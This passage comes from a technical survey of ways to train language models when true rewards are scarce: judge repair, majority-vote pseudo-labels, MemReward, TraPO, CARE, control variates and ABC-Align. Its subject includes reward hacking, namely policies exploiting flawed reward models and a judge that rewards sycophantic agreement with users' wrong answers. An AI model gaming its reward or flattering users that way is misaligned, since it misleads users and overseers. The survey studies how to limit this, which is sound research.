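| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Reweighted trial policy | 1.0% | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician, supplied the labels and the quality scores. The gain over the untrained policy was tiny, so the main benefit was avoiding harm.

A second experiment used trivia questions with known answers. The user stated a wrong answer before the model responded, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time before training and 37.7 per cent after training on the unrepaired judge. Repairing the judge with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers still left the error rate above 33 per cent, while using 256 labels from the reweighted distribution brought it down to 2.1 per cent. Each question had only two possible answers, and a label set the judge's score for that answer exactly, so the repair did not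 have to generalize. Real reward models do have to generalize, so they may need many more labels, and a single trial policy may not reveal every exploit that the final policy finds.

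## True answers for a fraction of the questions, predicted rewards for the rest

Repairing a reward model takes new labels during the run. A developer may instead have answer keys for some questions and none for a much larger number. *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains on both sets. A verifier scores answers to the questions with keys, and a predicted reward replaces the verifier's score on the rest. PURE also had keys for only some questions, but it used its learned score on all of them. The important comparison is with training on only the questions with keys, which shows what the predicted rewards add.

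### Majority votes as pseudo-labels

A *pseudo-label* is a model-generated label used in training in place of a true one. The simplest method samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, trains on these rewards alone. It needs no reward model because the rewards depend only on how well the policy's answers agree with each other.

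Suppose a policy answers a question eight times. Five answers are 12, which is wrong, and three are 15, which is right.

| Answer | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the key |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (five times) | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (three times) | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The vote reverses every advantage. The update makes 12 more common, so 12 will probably win the next vote by a wider margin. Once all eight answers are 12, every advantage is zero and the vote can no longer correct the mistake. The faulty reasoning may also spread to other questions.

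In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes for mathematics questions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped quickly, and the share of correct votes fell steadily before the drop. In another run, they used the answer keys only to remove questions whose vote was wrong. That run stayed stable, which is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the drop.

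### MemReward: predicting rewards from similar questions

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, replace the vote with a small learned predictor. It works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the starting policy answers the labelled questions, and a verifier scores the outputs.
2. A graph stores each question, each piece of reasoning and each final answer as a separate node. Links join a question to its outputs and to the seven labelled questions whose text is most similar.
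3. A *graph neural network*, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, learns to predict the verdicts.
4. During reinforcement learning, each unlabelled question joins the graph through its seven nearest labelled questions. The network estimates the probability that each output is right, and the output earns 1 if the estimate is above 0.5.

In the published equations, the network receives the text of neighbouring outputs but not their verdicts, which are used only as training targets. Known rewards therefore influence the predictions for similar outputs through what the network has learned, not by direct copying.

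The training set had about 5,500 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and about 1,100 of them had labels. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks over six runs.

| Reward on the unlabelled 80% | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (questions left out) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Language model trained on the same labels | 63.3 | 75.7 |
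| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True answers | 70.5 | 79.1 |

With 20 per cent of the labels, MemReward achieved 96.6 per cent of the fully supervised score on the smaller policy and 97.3 per cent on the larger one. These percentages overstate MemReward's contribution, because training on the labelled questions alone already achieved 89 and 96 per cent. MemReward closed 69 per cent of the remaining gap to full supervision on the smaller policy and 39 per cent on the larger.

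Luo and colleagues tested larger shares of labels on the 3-billion-parameter policy. Raising the share from 20 to 70 per cent increased its score only from 77.0 to 78.6, which is 99.4 per cent of the score with full supervision. Without a run trained on the 70 per cent alone, it isn't clear how much the predictor still contributed.

#### What the random flips show

To test how much prediction errors matter, Luo and colleagues reversed each predicted reward with probability p on the smaller policy and left the true rewards alone. If the predictor were perfect, the average signal before standardization would be

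0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 2p)

which becomes negative when p is above 0.625.

| Share of predictions flipped | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signal with a perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Accuracy | 68.1 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 47.1 |

Flipping half of the predicted rewards left them with no information about the output, but lowered the policy's score by only one point, to 67.1. The policy scored 62.7 when the unlabelled questions were left out. On these figures, only about one point of MemReward's 5.4-point gain came from the information in its predictions.

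The rest is hard to explain. If the labels-only run also lasted 410 steps, it went through its 1,100 questions about 47 times and may have overfitted, whereas the mixed runs went through theirs fewer than ten times. But choosing checkpoints by validation score should have limited this. A useful control would keep the unlabelled questions in the batch and give them no reward.

The small loss is also weak evidence about exploitation, because the policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random flip. Luo and colleagues say their study doesn't cover systematic bias or exploitation.

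They also report that the predictor's accuracy stayed between 74.9 and 77.3 per cent throughout training on the larger policy. This is only weakly reassuring, because that policy ended up answering about 77 per cent of test questions correctly, so a predictor that accepted every answer would have been about as accurate by then. A predictor can also be accurate by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help GRPO compare answers to the same question. It would be more informative to track the false-positive rate and how often the predictor ranks a right answer above a wrong one in the same group.

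### TraPO: deciding which votes to trust

MemReward trains on every unlabelled question. TraPO (Trajectory-based Policy Optimization; Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to majority votes but uses only those it classes as reliable. It is based on the idea that the policy's performance on a question it is learning correctly should improve in much the same way as its performance on the labelled questions.

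For a labelled question, the *pass rate* is the share of correct answers among eight samples. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that agree with the majority. TraPO records these rates at every epoch (one pass through the data), which gives each question a trajectory. It then compares each unlabelled trajectory u with the average trusted trajectory v:

similarity = Σ uₜvₜ / (√Σ uₜ² × √Σ vₜ²)

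For the first eight epochs in the main experiments, the policy trains only on labelled questions while trajectories for the unlabelled ones build up. After that, TraPO adds an unlabelled question if its similarity is in the top 10 per cent or at least 0.4. Its trajectory then joins the trusted set, so a mistaken addition slightly changes the standard for later ones.

The formula has two weaknesses, which a made-up example shows. Suppose the trusted average over four epochs is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6.

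| Agreement with the majority | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.999 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.76 |

All three questions pass the 0.4 threshold, even the one on which agreement collapses. Pass rates are never negative, so low similarities are rare, and the published rule should admit nearly every question. The other weakness is that agreement rises in the same way whether the policy is learning the right answer or settling on a wrong one, so the first row could describe either case.

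The method therefore depends on an empirical link between trajectory similarity and accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found. Accuracy on the 10 per cent of unlabelled questions with the most similar trajectories was over 40 points higher than on the 10 per cent with the least similar trajectories.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Method | Accuracy (%) |
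|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority vote | 38.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Answer keys | 39.4 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Keys, plus every vote | 39.2 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 | 0 | Answer keys | 43.1 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 | 0 | Answer keys | 45.5 |

Adding every vote to the 1,000 labelled questions didn't help, but adding selected votes raised accuracy by 3.2 points. With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched training on 45,000. According to the abstract, TraPO did better on every benchmark, but it scored lower on AIME 2024 and AMC and tied on Minerva. Repetition may also explain some of the match, since Yang and colleagues note that many passes over a small, well-chosen set can beat fewer passes over a large one.

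#### A less favourable repeat

Members of the same group later compared TraPO with a new method of their own in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on harder mathematics problems, with labels for 10 per cent of them. TraPO averaged 43.8 per cent, barely above the 43.2 per cent from using the labels plus every vote. About 82 per cent of the votes TraPO selected were correct, but it selected only 12 per cent of the correct votes available. The published threshold seems too loose to exclude so many, so the code may differ from the formula.

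GeoMin instead uses the policy's internal activations, modelling their typical directions for right and wrong answers to labelled questions. It accepts a vote if the majority answers' activations resemble those of right answers and the minority answers' activations resemble those of wrong ones. This identified 88.5 per cent of the correct votes with 89.5 per cent precision, and the policy averaged 47.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent under full supervision.

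However, more of GeoMin's lead over TraPO comes from better use of the labelled questions than from better selection of votes. GeoMin first trains on labelled questions alone, with extra weight on those where right and wrong answers look alike internally. Without the later semi-supervised stage, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, at about 46.2, which is still 2.4 points above TraPO.

### RLAVR: choosing which questions to label

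MemReward and TraPO start with a random set of labelled questions. Wang and colleagues ask which questions are worth labelling, and call the problem RLAVR (Reinforcement Learning with Active Verifiable Rewards). Their score for a question, the *corrective advantage gap* (CAG), measures how much a true label would change the update:

CAG = √Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i under the true label, and Ãᵢ is its advantage under the majority vote. In one example, a question about lost games, the vote chose 3, which two of the eight samples gave. The right answer, 6, appeared once, and the CAG was 4.41. The table gives the CAG for other groups of eight samples.

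| The eight answers | CAG |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, none is right | 2.83 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, one is right | 4.88 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, three are right | 5.66 |

The last row is the earlier example with 12 and 15, where the label reverses the whole update. If no answer is right, the label only cancels a harmful update. Wang and colleagues prove that a higher CAG lowers the maximum alignment between the update from the vote and the update from the true label. In the simplest case, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − CAG² / (2G), where G is the group size. For the question about lost games, the cosine is −0.22, so the two updates point in somewhat opposite directions.

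#### Estimating the score before paying for the label

Calculating CAG requires the true label, so the method, CARE, has to estimate it. Two small networks read the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the answers divide. At each step, CARE does the following:

1. One network estimates the probability that each vote is right. The questions with the highest estimates keep their pseudo-labels, and CARE multiplies their advantages by that probability.
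2. For the other questions, the second network predicts how many of the answers outside the majority are right, which gives an expected CAG.
3. The questions with the highest expected CAG receive true labels.
4. The policy skips the remaining questions, and both networks train on the new labels.

For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies, 20 per cent of each batch received true labels, 25 per cent kept its votes, and 55 per cent went unused. The table compares the method's average accuracy with that of several alternatives. In the logic puzzles, the solver must work out which people in a group are telling the truth.

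| Task and policy size | Votes only | Random 20% labelled | Highest true CAG labelled | CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

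On mathematics, CARE beat random choice by 2.8, 4.9 and 8.1 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the choice of questions, because CARE also discarded most of the doubtful votes, while the random runs trained on every remaining vote, right or wrong. The runs in the column for highest true CAG give a better comparison, because they also kept every remaining vote and differ from the random runs only in which questions received labels. Compared with random choice, they gained −0.1, 2.8 and 4.1 points. CARE did better than these runs with only an estimate of CAG, probably because it dropped doubtful votes.

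The logic results give a stronger reason to choose the labelled questions carefully. Labelling a random fifth of the questions left the 8-billion-parameter policy at 10.5 per cent, slightly below its 12.4 before training, while labelling the same number chosen by true CAG raised it to 82.9. True answers for a random share of the questions therefore don't reliably make training work when the other rewards are badly wrong.

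On mathematics, choosing the questions the policy seemed least certain about worked no better on average than choosing at random. One reason may be that selecting by uncertainty tends to miss questions where most of the policy's answers agree on the same wrong answer, which do more damage than questions where its guesses are scattered.

Wang and colleagues also varied the label budget on the smallest policy. CARE matched full supervision with labels for 40 per cent of each batch and exceeded it with 80 per cent. These shares aren't directly comparable with MemReward's, because CARE's runs went through about 17,400 questions twice and the questions to label were selected again on each pass. A 20 per cent budget could therefore have covered up to 40 per cent of the distinct questions.

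### Before the run, in rounds or at every step

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, a software framework that includes TraPO and GeoMin, separate decisions about labels into those made before training, during it and between rounds. The three methods here differ in a similar way:

| Method | Questions with true labels | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MemReward | Random, fixed before the run | All used, with a predictor that doesn't change |
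| TraPO | Random, fixed before the run | Selected again at each epoch after the warm-up |
| CARE | Chosen at every step | Most reliable votes kept at every step, the rest dropped |

Choosing the questions to label before the run is the easiest to organize, because people can finish labelling before training starts. Choosing them at every step uses the latest information, but the labels are then needed immediately. CARE uses about 13 labels per step for roughly 540 steps. In the experiments, these came from an existing answer key. If a person needed five minutes for each label, every step would be delayed by about an hour.

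Labelling in rounds is a plausible compromise. The policy could train for a while on the labels it has, then people could label the questions with the highest expected CAG. None of these studies tests that schedule, but DE-Venus supports saving new labels and corrections between runs, which also leaves a record of what changed.

The most useful questions almost certainly change as the policy improves, because CAG depends on the policy's current answers. A question might score 2.83 while the policy never gets it right, 5.66 when a minority of its answers are right, and 0 once a majority are. Wang and colleagues don't measure how much the ranking shifts over a run, and each question came up only twice because they made two passes through the data. Running CARE with a ranking fixed after the first pass would show whether constant updating is worth the effort.

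Estimates of which votes are reliable also seem to improve during training. In GeoMin, the activations for right and wrong answers overlap at first and separate later, and skipping the initial training on labelled questions lowered performance by 3.7 points. This is a reason not to rely on selection too early. Waiting is risky too, because a question's score also falls to zero when all eight answers agree on the same mistake. By then a true label gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, so the label has to come while the policy still sometimes gets the question right.

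## Multi-fidelity policy gradients: correcting many cheap samples with a few true ones

MemReward and TraPO treat a predicted reward as if it were true, so its errors directly affect the update. Engineers have long faced a similar problem. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, notes that one three-dimensional airflow simulation can take over ten hours on a high-performance computer, and a design search needs many evaluations. *Multi-fidelity optimization* uses a faster, approximate model (*low-fidelity*) for most of them and an accurate model (*high-fidelity*) for a few. In a training run, the predicted reward corresponds to the low-fidelity model and ground truth to the high-fidelity one.

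Engineers also encounter exploitation, and they call the result a *false optimum*, a design that is best according to the approximate model but not in reality. Jin warns that a search using only the approximate model will very likely settle on one.

### Limiting the distance between checks

One remedy is to limit how far the search can move before the next true evaluation. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapt a standard method for this. The search finds a promising step using the cheap model, evaluates the new design with the accurate model, and calculates

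ratio = improvement found / improvement predicted

The ratio sets the *trust radius*, which is the maximum length of the next step. With the thresholds they describe as typical, the rule is:

| Ratio | Limit on the next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | A fraction of the step just taken |
| 0.10 to 0.75 | The length of the step just taken |
| Above 0.75 | Longer than before, up to a fixed maximum |

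Suppose the approximate model predicts an improvement of 0.10 and the accurate model gives 0.02. The ratio is 0.2, so the search keeps the new design, but its next step can't be longer than this one. If the accurate model had given only 0.005, the ratio would be 0.05 and the limit would shrink, perhaps to half the last step. A more cautious engineer could raise the lower threshold to 0.25, so that a ratio of 0.2 would also shrink the limit. If the design gets worse, the search shrinks the limit and returns to the previous design.

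Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this procedure converges towards a point where the true objective has zero slope. One condition is that the approximate model must match the true objective's value and slope at the start of every step. Engineers can rescale the model to match if they can calculate the true slope. A reward model isn't guaranteed to match, and if its slope points the wrong way at the current policy, shorter steps will still make the policy worse, though more slowly.

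The ratio could still give a useful warning in a language-model run, where the "step" might be the KL divergence allowed between checks. But measuring it would take many checks. If the policy is right about half the time, comparing 500 checked outputs from before a step with 500 from after it gives a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the error to one point would take about 5,000 outputs from before the step and 5,000 from after it.

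### Setting how often to check

A developer can also vary the share of evaluations that use the true objective. Jin and Sendhoff (2002), in *Approximate fitness functions*, do this for evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random variations of the best designs so far and keeps the most successful. A neural network serves as the cheap model. The search runs in cycles of a fixed number of generations, and after each cycle this rule sets how many generations of the next one will use the true objective:

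k = k_min + ⌊(E / E_max) × (k_max − k_min)⌋

E is the network's recent prediction error, E_max is the largest error allowed, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a cycle of ten generations with a minimum of one checked generation and a maximum of ten, an error at 30 per cent of the allowed level leads to three checked generations, and one at 80 per cent leads to eight. The minimum is usually one because a cycle with no checked generations would give the search no new information about the error. The search also uses the true results to retrain the network. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) describes a later method based on the same principle. It changes the number of generations between retrainings according to how well the surrogate model last performed.

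The rule can require a lot of checking. On a 12-dimensional test problem, Jin and Sendhoff's network misled the search even after training on 1,450 points. When they picked designs to check at random, the search succeeded only if they checked at least nine of the 12 designs in each generation. Checking the designs with the best predicted scores worked much better, and retraining the network on the results helped further, but about half the designs still needed a true evaluation.

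They then applied the adaptive rule to a turbine blade. The search found a blade about as good as one found using only the accurate simulation, and cut computing time by just over 30 per cent.

In both engineering methods, the search still optimizes the cheap model between checks, so it can still move towards that model's errors.

### The control variate

A *control variate* has the narrower purpose of cancelling some of the chance variation in a small sample of ground-truth checks. Suppose a reward model gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 0.60. A developer checks ten at random and finds five correct. The reward model's average for those ten is 0.70, so they are probably better on average than the whole batch. Subtracting the excess of 0.10 lowers the estimated accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent.

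To put this in general terms, let X be an output's true score, Y its cheap score, and μ the average cheap score over everything the policy might write. The corrected score is

Z = X + c(Y − μ)

where c is a fixed coefficient. The example used c = −1. On average Y − μ is zero, so

E[Z] = E[X] + c(E[Y] − μ) = E[X]

The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average, however inaccurate the cheap score is. The coefficient affects only the variance:

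Var(Z) = Var(X) + 2c Cov(X, Y) + c² Var(Y)

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to c, 2 Cov(X, Y) + 2c Var(Y), is zero. The best coefficient and the resulting variance are

c* = −Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y)

Var(Z) = Var(X) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(Y) = (1 − ρ²) Var(X)

where ρ is the correlation between the true and cheap scores. With the correction, n true samples are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) uncorrected ones. Since the formula squares ρ, a cheap score that is reliably wrong helps as much as one that is reliably right.

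These formulas assume that μ is known exactly, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from a finite number of cheap samples. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance of the corrected average in that case as

Var(X) × ((1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / m)

where m is the total number of cheap scores, including those for the n checked samples. The table shows how many ordinary true samples ten corrected ones are worth.

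| Correlation | Cheap mean known exactly | 1,000 cheap scores | 100 cheap scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 50 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 503 | 337 | 85 |

The correction helps little unless the correlation is high. Even at a correlation of 0.5, it helps only as much as three extra checks would.

The best split of a budget also depends on the correlation. If a true sample costs W times as much as a cheap one, the variance is lowest with

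√(W × ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

cheap samples for each true one, with a minimum of one. When a true sample costs 100 times as much, that means about 21 cheap samples at a correlation of 0.9 and about six at 0.5. Compared with spending the same budget on true samples alone, the variance falls by 72 per cent in the first case and 16 per cent in the second.

### From an average to a policy gradient

A policy gradient is also an average over samples, so the same correction applies. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) use it to train simulated robots in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*. Here a sample is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. X is the trajectory's contribution to the policy update in the accurate environment, and Y is its contribution in a simulator that takes less compute.

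The correction works only if the two contributions are correlated, and two independent attempts would have little in common. Liu and colleagues therefore create matched pairs:

1. The policy acts in the accurate environment, and the algorithm saves the starting state and the random numbers used to choose actions.
2. The algorithm resets the cheap simulator to the same starting state, and the policy acts there using the same random numbers.
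3. The policy makes many more independent attempts in the cheap simulator, which provide an estimate of μ.
4. The algorithm estimates c from recent pairs and calculates the corrected update.

The policy chooses each action by adding random noise to an average action for the current state. If the noise is 1.2 standard deviations above average in one environment, it is also 1.2 standard deviations above average in the other. The two robots can still reach different states because their environments have different physics.

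#### Results with good and bad simulators

The three main tasks were controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The original simulation served as the low-fidelity environment. The "true" environment was also a simulation, with gravity or friction set to 0.5 to 5 times the original level. Each update used 100 true samples and up to 100 times as many low-fidelity ones. Liu and colleagues ran each main experiment with 20 random seeds.

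When the physics differed by no more than a factor of two, the correction significantly improved performance on the hopper and walker tasks in all eight settings, compared with training on the true samples alone. Training only in the low-fidelity simulator did not do this consistently, and neither did DARC or PAR, two methods that adjust the simulator's rewards to allow for the different physics. These alternatives sometimes gained more when the simulator was a good guide, since they learn from its rewards directly.

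Results with poor simulators varied:

- **Five times the gravity (hopper).** The correlation fell almost to zero, and the method did about as well as training on true samples alone.
- **A misleading simulator (half-cheetah).** Training only in the simulator and using DARC both made the policy significantly worse. The correction left performance roughly unchanged. PAR did best at mild and moderate differences, but only after separate tuning for each task.
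- **Five times the friction (half-cheetah).** The correction became unstable late in training and ended with a lower average score than true samples alone. Liu and colleagues suspect noise in the estimated coefficient. The alternatives did much worse.
- **The opposite reward (hopper).** The cheap simulator penalized whatever the true environment rewarded. A policy trained only in the simulator learned to end each attempt as quickly as possible, but the corrected method did substantially better than training on the true samples alone.

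The last result follows from the squared correlation, since reversing the low-fidelity reward also reverses the sign of the coefficient. It doesn't show that the method works with every bad reward, because a reward unrelated to the truth contains none of the information that a reversed reward fully preserves.

The correction helped less when more true samples were available. On a hopper with 20 per cent more friction, it clearly helped with 100 or 200 true samples per update but made little difference above 500.

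### The 2026 version and its safeguards

The 2025 method builds on REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that needs complete attempts at a task. The 2026 version extends it to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a second network to predict future rewards and can learn from short segments. Liu and colleagues found that substituting PPO without other changes often made the updates noisier, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. Paired attempts diverge when they are long, which weakens the correlation between them, and a coefficient estimated from only a few pairs can be badly wrong.

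To keep the pairs similar, the new method regularly resets the paired simulation to states recorded in the true environment. It applies the correction only if the correlation is distinguishable from zero at 90 per cent confidence and the corrected values vary less than the uncorrected ones. Otherwise, it sets c to zero and learns from the true samples alone. Without these tests, the correction increased the variance in most training iterations in one set of experiments.

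The resets make the estimate slightly biased. The paired simulations now restart from states that occur in the true environment, but the independent ones that supply μ do not, so their averages can differ. If the paired average is 0.55 and the independent average is 0.50, a coefficient of −0.8 shifts the estimate by −0.04. Liu and colleagues considered resetting the independent simulations to the same states, which would remove the bias. But then the correction couldn't reduce the variation from having only a few true starting points.

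The method improved on PPO with true data alone in 14 of 16 combinations of simulated robot, terrain and data budget. In the other two, the difference was too small to detect. On the hardest task, a humanoid crossing rough ground, the method at its three smallest budgets matched PPO trained with 16 times as much true data. PPO alone scored close to zero with the same true data, so part of the benefit was avoiding complete failure.

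Liu and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to pick up a cube, using only four real attempts per update and 80 updates. Success rose from 40.0 to 91.7 per cent with the correction and to 55.0 per cent without it. Every corrected run beat every uncorrected one, though there were only three of each. The correlation between paired attempts was about 0.6, which should make four real attempts only about as informative as six without the correction. That small increase doesn't obviously explain such a large gain. Updates from four attempts may be so noisy that a modest reduction in noise helps a lot, or some of the gain may have come from the bias, if the simulator happened to push the policy in a useful direction.

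### The same correction for a language model

Neither robot study used a reward model or trained a language model, so applying the results to language models trained with reward models is an inference from the mathematics. Parts of the method should be easier to apply there, because a reward model and a ground-truth check can score the same output. The developer then doesn't need to match starting states or random numbers, and the paired samples can't diverge. If the developer randomly selects which outputs to check, the bias from the resets also disappears.

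Suppose the policy writes N outputs, the reward model scores them all, and the developer checks n. With c = −1, the corrected update is

average of s × g over all N outputs + average of (r − s) × g over the n checked outputs

where s is the learned score, r is the true score, and g is the direction that makes the output more likely. The first term is ordinary training on the reward model. The second uses the checked outputs to estimate the reward model's error and remove it.

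Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs includes 20 with a trick that earns a learned score of 1 but a true score of 0. The first term rewards the trick with a total weight of 20/1,000, or 0.02. If the developer checks 100 outputs, two will contain the trick on average, and the second term penalizes them with a total weight of 2/100, also 0.02. The two terms cancel, so the trick gains nothing on average, even though its learned score is still 1.

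Any single update can still be wrong. There is about a 12 per cent chance that none of the 100 checked outputs contains the trick, in which case the update reinforces it. If the sample contains four, the penalty is twice as large as it should be. These errors average out over repeated samples from the same policy, but the policy changes after every step. A developer who can't tolerate such swings may prefer some bias in exchange for lower variance, as ABC-Align does.

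#### Exploitation as falling correlation

As a trick spreads, more of the outputs with high learned scores are wrong, so the correlation between learned and true scores should fall. This would make the correction less useful without making it biased. In a batch of 1,000 with 100 checks, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 369 checks used alone at a correlation of 0.9, but only 109 at 0.3. Exploitation would therefore make training less efficient, whereas in ordinary training on a reward model it changes what the policy learns to do. No source here tests this prediction on a language model, and the reversed-reward experiment shows that the relationship isn't always so simple. If the trick becomes the main reason for a high score, the correlation could turn negative and the correction would become useful again.

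The coefficient has to be adjusted for these changes. Suppose the learned and true scores have equal variance and the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.3 while c stays at −0.9. The variance is then 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.27 times the variance without correction. The estimate is still unbiased, but the reward model now adds noise. The 2026 tests for switching off the correction would probably be just as necessary here.

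Developers would also need enough checks to estimate the correlation reliably. With ten checked outputs, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9. With 100, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. These intervals are approximate, especially for pass-or-fail scores, but they suggest that developers should pool checks from several steps before concluding that exploitation has begun. A falling correlation can also have harmless causes. For example, if the policy starts getting nearly everything right, there is little variation left in the true scores to predict.

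The correlation that matters is also the one between the two contributions to the update, which can differ from the correlation between raw scores. Like MemReward's predictor, a reward model could match the truth well across a batch just by separating easy questions from hard ones, but that would hardly reduce the noise in GRPO's updates. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would undermine the guarantee because that standard deviation is calculated from noisy rewards.

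#### Measuring instead of training

Other language-model work already uses control variates. According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), many RLHF software libraries use one to estimate the KL divergence between two models. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses one to combine human and model-generated preferences when estimating how often one model's outputs beat another's. That method only evaluates models, so the policy doesn't change in response to the score.

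A developer could use the same estimate to decide when to stop trusting a reward model. The trust-region ratio needed about 5,000 checked outputs before and after each step for a standard error of one point. At a correlation of 0.9, about 950 would be enough, provided the reward model scores so many outputs that its average is almost exact. At 0.3, it would take about 4,550, so measuring true quality would require more checks just as the policy began to exploit the reward model.

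## ABC-Align: setting the weight on true labels from estimated bias

A control variate keeps the update right on average, but with only a few checked outputs any single update can be very noisy. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) allows some bias to reduce this noise. During training, it estimates how biased the proxy signal is and uses the estimate to set the weight on true labels. The method builds on a statistical technique called *prediction-powered inference*.

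### Many pseudo-labels and a measured correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, wrote for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. To estimate an average, they use

estimate = average of f over N unlabelled items − average of (f − y) over n labelled items

where f is the pseudo-label and y the true label. This is the control variate with a coefficient of −1.

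Suppose a judge accepts 70 per cent of 10,000 outputs. A person checks 100 others, chosen at random, and accepts 60 of them, while the judge accepts 72. The judge is 12 points too generous, so the estimate is 58 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(f − y) / n + Var(f) / N)

If the judge wrongly accepted 14 of the 100 and wrongly rejected 2, the margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 9.6 for the 100 checks alone. A million more pseudo-labels would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 checks.

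The method requires that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution and that the predictor be independent of the labelled data. A developer who retrains a reward model on some labels therefore can't use those labels to measure its bias, because its errors on them will look too small.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) replaces the fixed coefficient on the pseudo-label terms with an adjustable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this to comparing translation systems. The reduction in human labels again depends on a squared correlation, in this case between the metric's score differences and human score differences.

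*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to training. Its method, PP-SSL, corrects the gradient at each step and adjusts λ during the run.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use a similar correction to train image generators on preferences, and their analysis helps explain why unbiased corrections are noisy. Their loss is equivalent to training on pseudo-labels everywhere, except that each labelled item gets the target

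f + (total items / labelled items) × (y − f)

If people label 100 of 1,000 pairs, a pair that the judge marks 1 and the person marks 0 gets a target of 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. Each disagreement counts ten times because it also represents the judge's errors on pairs that nobody checked.

### Two weights with separate effects

ABC-Align combines three average gradients at each step:

- T, from the true labels on the n labelled items in the batch
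- P, from the pseudo-labels on the same n items
- Q, from the pseudo-labels on N other items

The update is

P + a(T − P) + b(Q − P)

Training uses only true labels when a = 1 and b = 0, and only pseudo-labels when a = 0 and b = 1. PP-SSL fixes a at 1 and tunes only b.

P and Q have the same expected value, because their items come from the same distribution. The term b(Q − P) therefore averages to zero, and b affects only the noise. The expected value of T is the true gradient, so

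expected update = true gradient + (1 − a) × (pseudo-label gradient − true gradient)

At a = 1 the bias disappears, at a = 0.5 half of it remains, and at a = 0 all of it does.

### The best weight on the true labels

If N is very large and b has its best value, the expected squared error of the update is

(1 − a)² × B² + a² × S/n

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

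a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the gap between the average pseudo-label gradient and the true gradient. S is the part of the variance in one item's true-label gradient that its pseudo-label gradient can't predict:

S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

where σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the two gradients for a single item and C is their covariance. The n in the formula is the number of labelled items in one batch, not in the whole dataset. The best value of b is (1 − a*) + a* × C/σ_f².

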